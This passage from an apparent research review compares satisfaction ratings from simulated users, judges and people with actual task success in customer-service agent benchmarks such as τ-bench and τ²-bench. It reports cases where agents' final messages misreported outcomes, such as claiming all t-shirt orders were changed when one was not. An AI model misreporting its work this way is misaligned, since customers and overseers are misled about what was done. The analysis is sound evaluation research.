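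This doesn't make the judge the better choice. On tasks that involved an action, such as sending an offer, the simulator's ratings separated successes from failures somewhat better than the judge's, with an AUC of 0.62 against 0.56. The annotators and the judge both rated from outside the conversation, and the annotators, unlike the simulator, didn't have the original task.

### Other comparisons of success verdicts

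Satisfaction scores are more common in this research than plain verdicts on whether the agent did its task. Li and colleagues asked their simulated users for both. The simulated user judged the task done in 56% of 800 runs where the agent had failed an action task, and still did so in 27% of them after seeing what had changed on the website.

These rates look much more lenient than GPT-5.1's slightly harsh answers, but the reference is an automatic check of the website, not a person. In some of the runs counted as failures, the agent had also correctly stopped because the user wanted to review a draft. Li and colleagues separately examined 205 other failed runs in which the agent had no such reason to stop. The simulated user initially approved 46% of them. It approved 55% of those where the agent's final message misreported the outcome and 41% of those where the message was accurate.

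A person who read the same misleading message could easily have been fooled too. The annotators in this study rated satisfaction but did not judge for themselves whether the whole task was done, so the figures can't show whether simulated users approve more failures than people would. Misleading messages explain only some of the simulated user's mistaken approvals, since it also approved many failures that the agent had reported accurately.

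The study of ambiguous questions is a closer comparison, because its annotators took the user's role and knew the intended meaning, as the simulator did. The simulator leaned slightly towards rejection, as GPT-5.1 did on τ-bench, but it was satisfied in only three fewer of the 89 conversations than the annotators were, a difference that chance alone would often produce. It still approved almost half of the answers that the annotators rejected.

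## Does a satisfied user mean a finished task?

The comparisons so far have used people's ratings as the standard. Developers who want an agent to finish its tasks can rely on those ratings only if they reflect whether the task was finished. Bodhwani and colleagues tested this by comparing satisfaction ratings from people and models with τ²-bench's automatic reward. The models agreed closely with people about which conversations were satisfying, but those conversations were no more likely to be successful than the others.

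### As satisfied with failures as with successes

The three annotators rated 150 conversations, 85 from the online shop and 65 from the airline. According to the automatic reward, the agent succeeded in 64 and failed in 86 (57.3%). The annotators' average satisfaction was 5 or higher out of 7 in 40 conversations, and the agent failed in 23 of those (57.5%). Choosing the conversations with high satisfaction was therefore no better than choosing at random for finding successes.

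Bodhwani and colleagues call the 57.5% a false-accept rate, but it is the share of approvals that failed. Their counts also give the false-approval rate. The table includes the two models in both of their roles, as a shopper who sees only the conversation and as a supervisor with the full record:

| Rater | Satisfied, of 150 | Satisfied, of 86 failures | Satisfied, of 64 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
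| Three people | 40 | 23 (27%) | 17 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as shopper | 84 | 50 (58%) | 34 (53%) |
| GPT-5.5 as shopper | 126 | 75 (87%) | 51 (80%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as supervisor | 63 | 30 (35%) | 33 (52%) |
| GPT-5.5 as supervisor | 57 | 29 (34%) | 28 (44%) |

If people's satisfaction had been the reward, the agent would have been rewarded as often for failing as for succeeding. Claude, in the shopper's role, gave satisfied ratings more than twice as often as people did at the same cutoff. GPT-5.5's count is harder to compare because its cutoff was one point lower.

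The supervisor ratings were more useful than the shopper ratings. On the larger set with 25 agents, 40.2% of all conversations failed, but only 20.0% of those Claude approved as a supervisor did. The AUC was 0.73 for the supervisor ratings and 0.49, about chance, for the shopper ratings.

Users were satisfied in only 40 conversations, so the 95% interval for the 57.5% is wide, from about 42% to 71%. Satisfaction could still be somewhat informative. The correlation between satisfaction and success is better evidence because it uses all 150 conversations. It was −0.15, with an interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.01, so judging from this sample, any positive relationship is probably very weak.

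The sample was unusual, though, because each simulated customer had one of six personalities, including an impatient and rude one, an anxious one and a sceptical negotiator. In the larger set with these personalities, the agent succeeded equally often with the anxious and the sceptical customers, but their shopper ratings differed by 1.2 points. Such differences in temperament change the ratings without changing the outcome, which weakens any link between ratings and outcomes. The 150 conversations also included agents that the researchers had broken on purpose.

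### Deliberately broken agents

Bodhwani and colleagues made twelve versions of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All had the same instructions and tools, and differed only in settings such as randomness, the maximum length of a reply and the number of steps allowed. Four versions had limits so tight that they could hardly complete anything. Averaging over the versions in each group gives:

| | Eight working versions | Four broken versions |
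|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 65% | 5% |
| People's satisfaction, 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 3.35 |
| Shopper rating by a model | 4.67 | 4.11 |
| Supervisor rating by a model | 4.24 | 2.25 |

People rated the four broken versions lower, but by less than a point on average. One of them is much of the reason the gap is so small. It could take only six steps before the conversation ended. A shop task usually requires the agent to identify the customer, find the order, make the change and confirm it, and this version ran out of steps before it could finish. It never succeeded, yet people gave it an average of 4.64, the second-highest score of all twelve versions.

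The other three broken versions had severe limits on reply length, so their messages could break off partway. People rated them between 2.69 and 3.12, lower than any working version. The annotators apparently noticed cut-off messages much more readily than missing work.

This may not hold for people who talk to the agent themselves. An annotator reads a few polite turns before the transcript ends, whereas a customer is left without a refund. Also, if the sample covered the twelve versions evenly, each average comes from only about a dozen conversations.

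### A second simulator and a different task

A simulator that expresses satisfaction too readily could make a failed conversation look satisfying to anyone who reads it. Bodhwani and colleagues therefore repeated some of the shop conversations with GPT-5.4 as the customer instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, keeping the agent and tasks the same. Each simulator had 216 conversations.

With the original simulator, the agent had failed its task in 52.9% of the conversations that satisfied the simulated shopper. With GPT-5.4 as the simulator, the rate was 69.8%. Both rates are far above the 20% that the researchers treat as an acceptable limit, and the researchers conclude that the problem doesn't depend on the simulator.

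That limit is a poor test of whether satisfaction is informative, because most of these conversations failed anyway. Judging by the average rewards, 68% failed with the original simulator and 79% with GPT-5.4. Conversations that satisfied the model failed less often than average, by 15 and 9 percentage points respectively. Many failed conversations still satisfied the model with both simulators, but its satisfaction was weakly informative here.

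The researchers also used 50 of the maths tutoring conversations collected by Dou and colleagues, in which real people talked to the assistant. These people rated 31 of the conversations at 8 or higher out of 10, but the result was wrong in 12 of the 31 (38.7%). In one problem, each of 11 players passes a ball to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes but gave the total as 165 instead of 330, and the person rated the conversation 10 out of 10.

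This result is believable because people who need a tutor may not be able to spot the tutor's mistakes. But the 38.7% alone is not enough to conclude that satisfaction was uninformative, since we would also need to know how often the other 19 conversations were wrong. The figure is also imprecise. With only 31 satisfied ratings, its 95% interval runs from about 24% to 56%.

### People who played the customer

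Participants in the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues played the customer themselves, unlike the annotators in the τ²-bench study. They could see the customer's goal and the agent's tool use when asked directly whether the agent had succeeded. They still judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check.

They also judged 33% of the conversations that passed the check to be failures or only partial successes. So they considered at most 67% of the passing conversations successful, slightly less than the 70.6% for conversations that failed the check. They also rated efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance nearly the same whether or not the conversation had passed.

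People approved 70.6% of the attempts that the database check marked as failed. A simulator that matched these participants perfectly would therefore have rewarded the agent for most of those failures. But the check may have been wrong, or it may have measured something other than what the customers wanted.

### What the raters saw and were asked

A customer often cannot tell from the conversation that the agent made a mistake. In one task from the τ²-bench study, Yusuf Rossi wanted the t-shirts in all his pending orders changed to purple, small, v-neck and polyester. The agent told him that both changes were complete, but it had not changed one of the orders. Annotators gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7.

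More evidence doesn't guarantee a better verdict, though. The model in the supervisor's role could see the goal and all the tool calls, and still scored the same conversation 7 out of 7. Twelve of the agent's thirteen tool calls were correct, so the mistake was easy to miss.

Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a rater's reliability depends on what evidence it can see, not on how capable the model is. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evidence, because the supervisor also had to prioritize company policy and resolving the task, while the shopper had to rate how the conversation felt. Li and colleagues' web tasks are a cleaner test. The same simulated user accepted about half as many failed runs after seeing what had changed on the site, although in some of the runs it then rejected, the agent had been right to stop.

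The wording of the question matters at least as much for the human annotators. They saw only the conversation, without the customer's written goal or the tool calls, and were told to rate the feeling of being served. The instructions included a warning that an agent "can feel great yet not actually solve your problem", so it is not surprising that their ratings were only weakly related to success. They also rated respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return, but nobody asked them whether the agent had done the task. If asked, they might have recognised some of the failures.

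Asking users directly about correctness is not enough either, as the τ-bench participants show. The programmers in the study by Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues agreed with their assistant's answers 91% to 94% of the time. The main question was how far the medical-records software met a requirement, on a four-level scale. On that question, the assistant's F1 score against two experts, which combines precision with the share of correct cases found, was only 0.38 out of 1. The programmers had held the conversation, had relevant training and were asked about correctness, but checking the assistant properly would have meant reading the code themselves.

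### Correct refusals

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. A customer can be unhappy with a correct refusal that passes the database check, or happy with a refund that breaks the rules and fails the check.

In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 81% of the conversations that people marked "no" because of a policy issue had passed the check, compared with about 64% of all conversations. So people recognised many correct refusals when the survey let them say so. If the 33% of passing conversations that people judged unsuccessful includes these answers, much of it isn't real disagreement with the check.

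The annotators in the τ²-bench study had no such option on their seven-point scale, and correct refusals may explain why they were, if anything, less satisfied with successes than with failures. The broken agents almost always failed and mostly got low ratings, which should have produced a positive correlation between success and satisfaction. Since the overall correlation was slightly negative, the annotators must have been more satisfied with the working agents' failures than with their successes, at least if the sample covered the versions fairly evenly. This would happen if the successes included refused requests and the failures included wrongly granted ones. Leaving out the tasks that call for a refusal would be an easy way to test this.

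Users can also want things that the check doesn't cover. When Li and colleagues had simulated users rephrase web tasks in their own words, 646 runs met every requirement of the original task. The simulated users gave only 62.7% of these runs the top rating, and rated 25.9% of them 3 or lower out of 5. When the agent received the original instruction unchanged, 84.1% of fully successful runs got the top rating. One simulated user asked for a simple dinner from a shop's two-for-one offers and got a list of options: pork chops or steak with bacon or sausage. The answer met three of the four requirements, but the user rated it 2 out of 5.

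For a developer, a low rating of this kind can be more informative than the check.

### Errors in the database check

The check itself is sometimes wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review an agent's full record on 112 τ²-bench tasks, including tool calls and database changes. The experts disagreed with the official result on 11 tasks. The benchmark had counted eight successes as failures and three failures as successes.

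In one of the eight, the customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly added 402 and 306 and answered 708. The benchmark's answer key had 1,628, which included the cancelled flights.

One of the three wrongly passed tasks is less clear-cut. A customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without processing either return. This left the database unchanged, which matched the expected result, so the task passed. Vaghasiya and colleagues count this as a failure, but the expected result may mean that the task's designers wanted a refusal or a transfer. Here, as *Veritas* (2026) found for some τ²-bench tasks, the official check cannot distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent does nothing.

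Faulty tasks probably explain only part of the disagreement in the τ-bench study. About 180 of the 495 conversations with people failed the check, and people approved about 127 of those. If people were right to approve all of these, the check wrongly failed 26% of all conversations. The experts found 8 such errors in 112 tasks, or 7%. They examined a newer version of the benchmark and a different agent, so the original error rate could well be higher, but it would have to be almost four times as high to explain all 127 approvals.

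In the τ²-bench study, an error rate of 7% would mean that about 11 of the 86 failures were really successes. Those errors would make a strong relationship between satisfaction and success look weaker, but it would still be visible.

Human customers add another kind of error because the check assumes they ask for exactly what the instruction describes. In one airline task from the τ-bench study, a participant gave the agent two reservation numbers, then said both were for the wrong trip. If a customer like this changes the wrong booking or forgets part of the request, the agent can do everything the customer asked and still fail the check. The customer would then be right to say the agent had succeeded. It is hard to know how many of the 127 approvals are like this without reading the conversations.

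### Satisfaction in usability tests

Research on ordinary software has found a stronger link between satisfaction and task completion. Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, collected data from 90 usability tests in which people used products such as websites, printers and accounting programs. Satisfaction with a task correlated with completing it at 0.51, and the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.68 depending on how they grouped the data.

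The correlation with completion was much lower, at 0.24, when people rated their satisfaction once at the end of the whole test instead of after each task. An earlier analysis, *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007), found a correlation of 0.16 between effectiveness and satisfaction across 73 studies. It covered a wider range of tasks, from clicking on targets to writing essays, and often had only one satisfaction score for a whole interface. The per-task correlation seems the better comparison for a simulator that gives a verdict after each task.

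Sauro's *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?* illustrates such a correlation with a larger set of 19,576 attempts, of which people failed 29%. They failed 17% of the attempts they gave the highest possible rating and 78% of those they gave the lowest. People were still fully satisfied with 14% of the tasks they failed, partly because they didn't always know they had failed.

With a slightly lower cutoff, at least 80% of the maximum score, people were satisfied with 27% of failures and 51% of successes. The τ²-bench annotators were also satisfied with 27% of failures, but with only 27% of successes. The cutoffs and scales differ, so the matching failure figures are partly a coincidence. Still, the gap between the success figures suggests that the annotators' ratings were uninformative mainly because successful conversations rarely satisfied them, which fits the explanation based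 on refusals and difficult customers.

People in usability tests also do the work themselves and can often see the result, such as whether the printer now has paper. An agent works out of sight and reports on its own work. Satisfaction is probably a better guide to success when the customer can see the result, although neither set of studies tested this directly.

Satisfaction can rise with success for AI agents as well. In tests of voice assistants, *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between users' overall satisfaction and the share of the task's steps that the assistant completed. The correlation appears to be calculated from each assistant's averages, and the assistants varied widely in quality, with one completing only 30% of the steps. Users could evidently tell poor assistants from good ones, but the correlation is weak evidence about how closely individual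 ratings track task completion.

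## Do agents succeed as often with simulated users as with people?

A simulator can mislead a developer even if all its verdicts are correct, because it also plays the customer. If its customers are easier to serve than people, the agent will complete more tasks in testing than after release. An agent might succeed with 80% of simulated users and 60% of people, and an error-free database check would still give a success rate of 80% in testing. In the reward formula, this error is in $s$, not in $f$ or $m$.

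In the two studies where people played the customer on τ-bench, agents usually succeeded more often with ordinary simulators than with people. The gap depends heavily on which model plays the customer, and agents do much worse with some simulators.

### Errors that cancel out

Overall success rates can match even when a simulator is wrong about every kind of task. Suppose a benchmark has as many hard tasks as easy ones, and an agent succeeds this often:

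| | With people | With simulated users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
| Easy tasks | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| All tasks | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this cancellation. Researchers sort the tasks into bins by difficulty, take the size of the difference in each bin and average over the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} w_b \left| s_b^{\text{people}} - s_b^{\text{simulator}} \right|$$

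Here $s_b$ is the agent's success rate in bin $b$, and $w_b$ is the bin's share of the conversations or tasks. In the example, the ECE is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 points. The measure comes from machine learning, where it tests whether a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to simulated users by replacing the model's confidence with the agent's success rate with those users.

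Even a perfect simulator would have an ECE above zero, because chance differences in each bin add up instead of cancelling. When Zhou and colleagues compared their three groups of participants with one another, the ECE was 8.1 points. A simulator with an ECE of about 8 is therefore roughly as close to people as one group of people is to another.

### Participants in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, so the average success rate with simulated users was 50% by design.

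Each participant did four tasks, two from the harder levels and two from the easier ones. The researchers removed names and personality hints from the instructions so that these would not affect how people or the simulator behaved.

With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, about five points below the simulated rate. The ECE was much larger than that gap, at 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulator but succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On the moderately hard tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator and 39.0% with people. These two difficulty levels account for more than half of the ECE.

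The result for the hardest tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study used the same runs to sort tasks by difficulty and to measure the agent's success with the simulator. An agent that normally completes a task one time in five will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and the task would then enter the study with 0% success. New runs with the same simulator would probably have produced some successes, so part of the gap would have appeared even if the simulator behaved exactly like people.

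This problem doesn't explain the overestimate on moderately hard tasks. The agent averaged 67.8% over all 115 shop tasks with this simulator, so chance was, if anything, more likely to have lowered the scores of tasks at the 60% level than to have raised them. But the 60% figure comes from 15 simulated conversations on three tasks, so its standard error is about 13 points.

Seshadri and colleagues also ran all 115 shop tasks with four different models as the customer. The agent, still GPT-4o, succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing only the customer changed the success rate by as much as 8.9 points. Sonnet 4.5 is newer than the benchmark and may have seen its tasks in training, so the researchers could not tell whether the agent did better with it for that reason or because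 Sonnet 4.5 is more capable.

### Dialect, age and country

The participants in the United States were White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The researchers recruited about 40 speakers of each dialect in each age group, except that they found only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over.

| Age | Standard American English: success | ECE, in points | African American Vernacular English: success | ECE, in points |
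|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 | 33.4% | 20.5 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 50% of the time with the simulator. The ECE for these speakers was still 11.7 points, so the averages were close partly because errors cancelled out.

With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent succeeded 39.4% of the time, and the ECE was 20.3 points. The difference between the two groups' success rates remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was 8 points among the youngest participants and 19 among the oldest, though the last figure is uncertain because there were few older speakers. Since one group was entirely White and the other entirely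 Black, the researchers can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

The participants in the other three countries were all aged 18 to 34, with about 40 from each country. The agent succeeded 46.2% of the time in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and the differences between countries were not significant. The ECE was 18.9 points for India, 17.6 for Nigeria and 15.6 for Kenya, but the gap between India and Kenya means little because ECE varies a lot by chance in groups this small. Forty people with four tasks each provide about 27 conversations per difficulty level, which gives each level's success rate a standard error of about 9 points.

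Giving the simulator a local name and city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, didn't reliably reduce the error. When Seshadri and colleagues tried this, the error fell by 7.9 points for India but rose by 8.6 points for Kenya.

### Thirty-one simulators and one agent

Zhou and colleagues used far more tasks and simulators, and a newer agent, GPT-5.2. It passed the database check in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the 27 general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, and lower with all four specialised models, which were trained to imitate users or human conversation.

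They defined a task's difficulty as the agent's average success across all the simulators, so a chance result with any one simulator hardly affected which bin a task fell into. The ECE of the general-purpose simulators ranged from 8.1 to 18.8 points, except for GPT-3.5-turbo at 33.9. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest ECE, 8.1 points, which was the same as the ECE between groups of people.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not act much like a person, though, scoring only 60.3 out of 100 on the User-Sim Index, which mostly measures behaviour. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 on the index but had an ECE of 17.2 points. A simulator's resemblance to people in conversation is a poor guide to whether it gives realistic success rates, so a developer who wants realistic rates has to measure them directly.

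### Why simulated customers may be easier to serve

Zhou and colleagues think simulated users make the agent's job easier by volunteering information, staying polite and rarely pushing back. When GPT-4o played the user, only 1% of its messages were three words or shorter, compared with 29% of people's. It used polite words in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Seshadri and colleagues found a similar gap in politeness, but their simulated conversations were about as long as the human ones.

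Getting all the details at once should help an agent that would otherwise forget to ask for them or misunderstand a partial request. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) measured how much of the task users reveal in their first message. People revealed 56%, while two newer models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still revealed 70% to 77% when prompted to play the user.

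Simulators also react more mildly to mistakes. In the airline task where both reservation numbers were for the wrong trip, the participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and asked the agent to help find the right reservation. Outside customer service, *PRISM-X* (2026) scored on a ten-point scale how readily users agreed with and validated an assistant. Simulated users averaged 3.41 and people averaged 1.18.

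These habits plausibly raise success rates, but Zhou and colleagues did not test which of them do. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) provides some evidence against the explanation based on early details. It kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and had seven models play the customer, all instructed to disclose information gradually. A judge model then checked whether each simulator had followed its instructions.

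Revealing information too early was the most common fault (480 cases), but the agent's success rate was on average only 4 points lower when it happened. Departing from the goal, for example by stopping too soon, was rarer (134 cases), but the success rate was 52 points lower when it happened. The conversations being compared may have differed in other ways, and an agent weaker than GPT-5.5 might benefit more from getting the details early.

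When the customer revealed too much early on, the agent did make about one fewer tool call per successful conversation. The success rate can therefore stay the same while the benchmark no longer tests whether the agent gathers information properly.

Attempts to make simulators behave more like people haven't consistently brought success rates closer to those with people either. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its ECE rose from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to limit its polite phrases, and the agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%. With 90 conversations in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance.

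People's mistakes may affect an agent's success as much as their manners do. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. They blamed the agent alone for 24% of the failures with people and 49% of those with simulated users. The participants could misread or forget their written instructions. Real customers would probably make fewer such mistakes, so the agent might do better with them than with the participants. But real customers would also make mistakes that participants could not, such as misremembering what they had ordered.

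### Simulators that make the agent fail more

Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates with specialised models to the models' limited ability to follow complex role-playing instructions, and point to their low scores on the User-Sim Index. One of the models, UserLM-8B, sometimes confused its role and introduced itself as a customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues reject the alternative explanation that these models are as difficult as real customers, or more so.

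The index only weakly supports this explanation, because some specialised models scored higher than some general-purpose ones. For example, UserLM-8B scored 62.0, higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the most accurate success rates.

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) provides better evidence. It compares new simulated conversations with 483 of the human ones from the study by Zhou and colleagues, again with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 61% of the time with people and 22% with the simulator UserLM. GPT-5.6 Terra labelled the main cause of each failure, after researchers had reviewed and corrected three batches of 100 labels. The user was the main cause of 21% of the failures with people and 75% of those with UserLM.

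Excluding failures that were not the agent's fault raises GPT-5.2's success rate to 75% with people and 70% with UserLM. The agent therefore did almost as well with UserLM as with people when the simulator played the user properly. This supports Zhou and colleagues' explanation, at least for UserLM.

A simulator can also seem human and still distort the success rate. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) developed a program that writes personas for simulated customers, such as a distracted commuter who answers one question at a time. Human annotators judged these customers to be people 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulator.

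Kantharuban and Mueller tried personas of this kind with GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer. The agent's success rate fell from 70% without the personas to 39% with them, which took it from 9 points above the rate with people to 22 points below. The annotators had judged conversations by a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and the personas may work better with that model. But the simulated customer caused more than half of the failures with GPT-5.4 Mini, which suggests that the personas interfered with the task.

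### A success rate from one simulator

An agent's reported success rate can differ by more than 20 percentage points depending only on which model simulates the customer. In the study by Jain and Sandhu, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 59% of shop tasks with GPT-5.4-mini as the customer and on 89% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes a similar jump for GLM-4.5-Air, from 57.0% on τ²-bench's shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer to 80.7% with Sonnet 5.

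Comparisons between agents are more reliable when all of them face the same simulator. *Rufus-Air* tested four agents with three simulators, and the agents ranked in the same order on telecom tasks each time. On shop tasks, Rufus-Air came first with every simulator, but it led by only 0.2 points when Sonnet 5 was the simulator. The test had no human customers, so it can't show which simulator gave the right order. The comparisons by Seshadri and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues don't settle this either, because each had people talk to only one agent. Even a shared simulator could put agents in the wrong order if it helps some more than others.

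Testing an agent with several simulators shows how much its success rate depends on which model simulates the user, but the average isn't necessarily close to the rate with people. With most of the general-purpose simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested, agents succeeded more often than they did with people, so averaging the results would also overestimate the rate.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. With 100 human conversations and a success rate near 64%, the 95% margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. A sample of that size is enough to detect an overestimate of 14 points, the largest in their study, but not an overestimate of 5 points.

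## What brings a simulator's ratings closer to people's?

A simulator's rating can differ from a person's because the two had different conversations, or because they judge the same conversation differently. Most attempted remedies work on the conversation, by making the simulator write and react more like a person. Few studies have tried to change how it judges. (Showing the rater the tool calls is a separate matter, since it mainly helps the rater match the database check.)

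### Profiles of real users

Dou and colleagues' 909 conversations were between 107 people and nine AI assistants. Of these, 450 were about maths problems and 459 were about writing emails or letters, blog posts and creative pieces.

GPT-4o then played the users. Given only the problem or the document topic, it wrote much longer messages than people did, about 90 words each in tutoring compared with people's 15.5. The researchers therefore added a profile that GPT-4o had extracted from the real person's conversation. A profile could cover what the person knew or wanted, how they wrote, and how they interacted, such as whether they asked for clarification. With the best profile for tutoring, the average message fell to 23.5 words.

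GPT-4o also served as the separate judge model that rated each finished conversation. The correlations below are Spearman's ρ with people's ratings, across the 27 groups of conversations:

| | Maths tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator without a profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simulator with the best profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Judge reading people's own conversations | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Cost per conversation, simulator with profile | $0.09 | $0.10 |
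| Cost per conversation, person | $5.33 | $6.50 |

The same judge gave all the ratings, so the improvement must come from the conversations. The third row shows roughly what this judge could achieve if the simulated conversations were as good as real ones. Profiles closed almost three quarters of the gap to that level in tutoring and less than half of it in document writing.

These correlations are probably somewhat higher than a developer testing a new assistant would get, because each profile came from the same conversation whose rating the simulated user was supposed to reproduce. If a poor tutor left someone confused, GPT-4o could record that the person was struggling with the concept, and the simulated user would then struggle too. The profile would then contain information about the assistant as well as the person. It would be a better test to take the profile from the same person's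 conversation with a different assistant. The researchers also tried several kinds of profile and reported the best one for each task, which tends to select correlations that are high partly by chance.

In document writing, people rated all the assistants similarly except for the two Phi-3 models, which did worse. Those two make up 6 of the 27 groups. If a simulator put these six groups at the bottom, as people did, and ranked the other 21 at random, its correlation would still average about 0.52. The simulator may therefore have reached 0.55 without a profile by doing little more than identifying the two weak assistants. The correlation of 0.70 with profiles suggests that they helped with at least some of the finer distinctions.

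### Instructions to act like a person

A persona prompt is easier to make than a profile because it needs no conversation with the person being simulated. In the 50-task test by Zhou and colleagues, a persona prompt raised GPT-5-mini's calibration error from 18 to 29 points and lowered its User-Sim Index score from 70.9 to 64.6, although some of its behaviour became more human.

Neither figure directly measures agreement in ratings, which makes up only one sixth of the index. The higher calibration error accounts for about 1.8 of the 6.3 points the index lost, so the other five parts must also have got worse on average. The test gives no reason to expect a persona prompt to improve a simulator's ratings, although a different prompt might do better. Zhou and colleagues conclude only that prompting is not a straightforward fix, because moving some behaviours closer to people's can move others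 further away.

### Good and bad shopping assistants

Examples of real conversations seem to work better than instructions. In *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), 897 paid participants looked for clothes with an AI assistant. About 80% of the shopping tasks used a helpful assistant, and the rest used one deliberately designed to misinterpret keywords, dwell on trivia and search with incomplete product information. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and recorded how they had felt at every turn.

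Average satisfaction was 0.38 with the good assistant and 0.23 with the bad one. Average frustration was 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one. People were not very satisfied even with the good assistant, and were only moderately frustrated with the bad one.

The researchers built three simulators from Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which said that the user's emotions would probably become more negative without progress and that an annoyed user could leave. The second also received the three most similar real conversations as examples each time it wrote a message. They fine-tuned the third, training it further on real conversations to predict what the users wrote.

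In one test, the simulators that used real conversations had access only to conversations with the good assistant. When they talked to the bad assistant, they still became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. *ConvApparel*, Google's shorter account of the study (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), describes the prompted simulator as unnaturally polite and patient, so telling a model that it will get annoyed is apparently not enough to make it act that way.

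This is encouraging for anyone who wants to test an agent unlike those in the training data. However, a judge model inferred the simulators' satisfaction and frustration from what they wrote, and the simulators never rated the assistants themselves, so the result concerns only how they expressed themselves.

### Readers agree with each other more than with the user

Meshi and colleagues also checked that judge model against the feelings that participants had reported, and had other people read the conversations for comparison. Agreement here is Kendall's τ:

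| Who is compared | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model and the user | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| Human readers and the user | 0.155 | 0.12 |
| Judge model and human readers | 0.579 | 0.485 |

The judge guessed how the user felt about as accurately as human readers did, and neither was very accurate. On average, the judge correctly rated the good assistant as more satisfying and less frustrating, but it exaggerated the difference between the assistants.

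The judge and the human readers agreed with each other much more than either did with the user. A model that matches human readers well can therefore still misjudge what users felt. This makes the high rank correlations that Bodhwani and colleagues found on τ²-bench weaker evidence of agreement with users, because their human ratings also came from readers.

The gap between simulated and human ratings may be smaller in customer service than in shopping, because a customer who wants a refund usually says so, while a shopper may never mention the tastes that determine whether they like a pair of shoes. Still, a simulator meant to agree with users needs to be tested against ratings from users.

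### An evaluation before each message

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, tried to improve the simulator's judgement directly. Their simulator writes a short private evaluation after each of the assistant's replies, before it writes its next message. The evaluation has five parts:

- a thought in the first person about whether the reply met the user's expectations
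- whether the assistant followed the instructions: yes, no or partially
- a rating from 1 to 5
- the user's reaction: critique, praise or neutral
- a summary of the feedback in two to five words, if the reaction isn't neutral

The simulator then writes the message with this evaluation in view. In one example, the user wants help with a browser extension and the assistant misunderstands. The simulator notes the misunderstanding, gives a 2 and records a critique, but its message is just "try something different". A judge model that saw only the message could infer that the user was unhappy, but the message doesn't give the reason.

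The training data came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The users had not written evaluations, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write about 239,000 from the transcripts. They instructed it to consider only things a user could notice, such as a wrong format, and not mistakes that a user would lack the knowledge to spot. They then trained Gemma 3 models of three sizes to produce both the evaluations and the users' messages.

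They tested the ratings in two ways. One test used 4,000 other WildChat conversations, where the reference ratings again came from Gemini. The other used the 909 conversations that Dou and colleagues had collected, where the people in the conversations had given the ratings. There the simulators rated each of the assistant's replies, and the researchers averaged these ratings for each conversation. The table shows Spearman correlations for the trained simulators and for ordinary Gemma models prompted to play the user:

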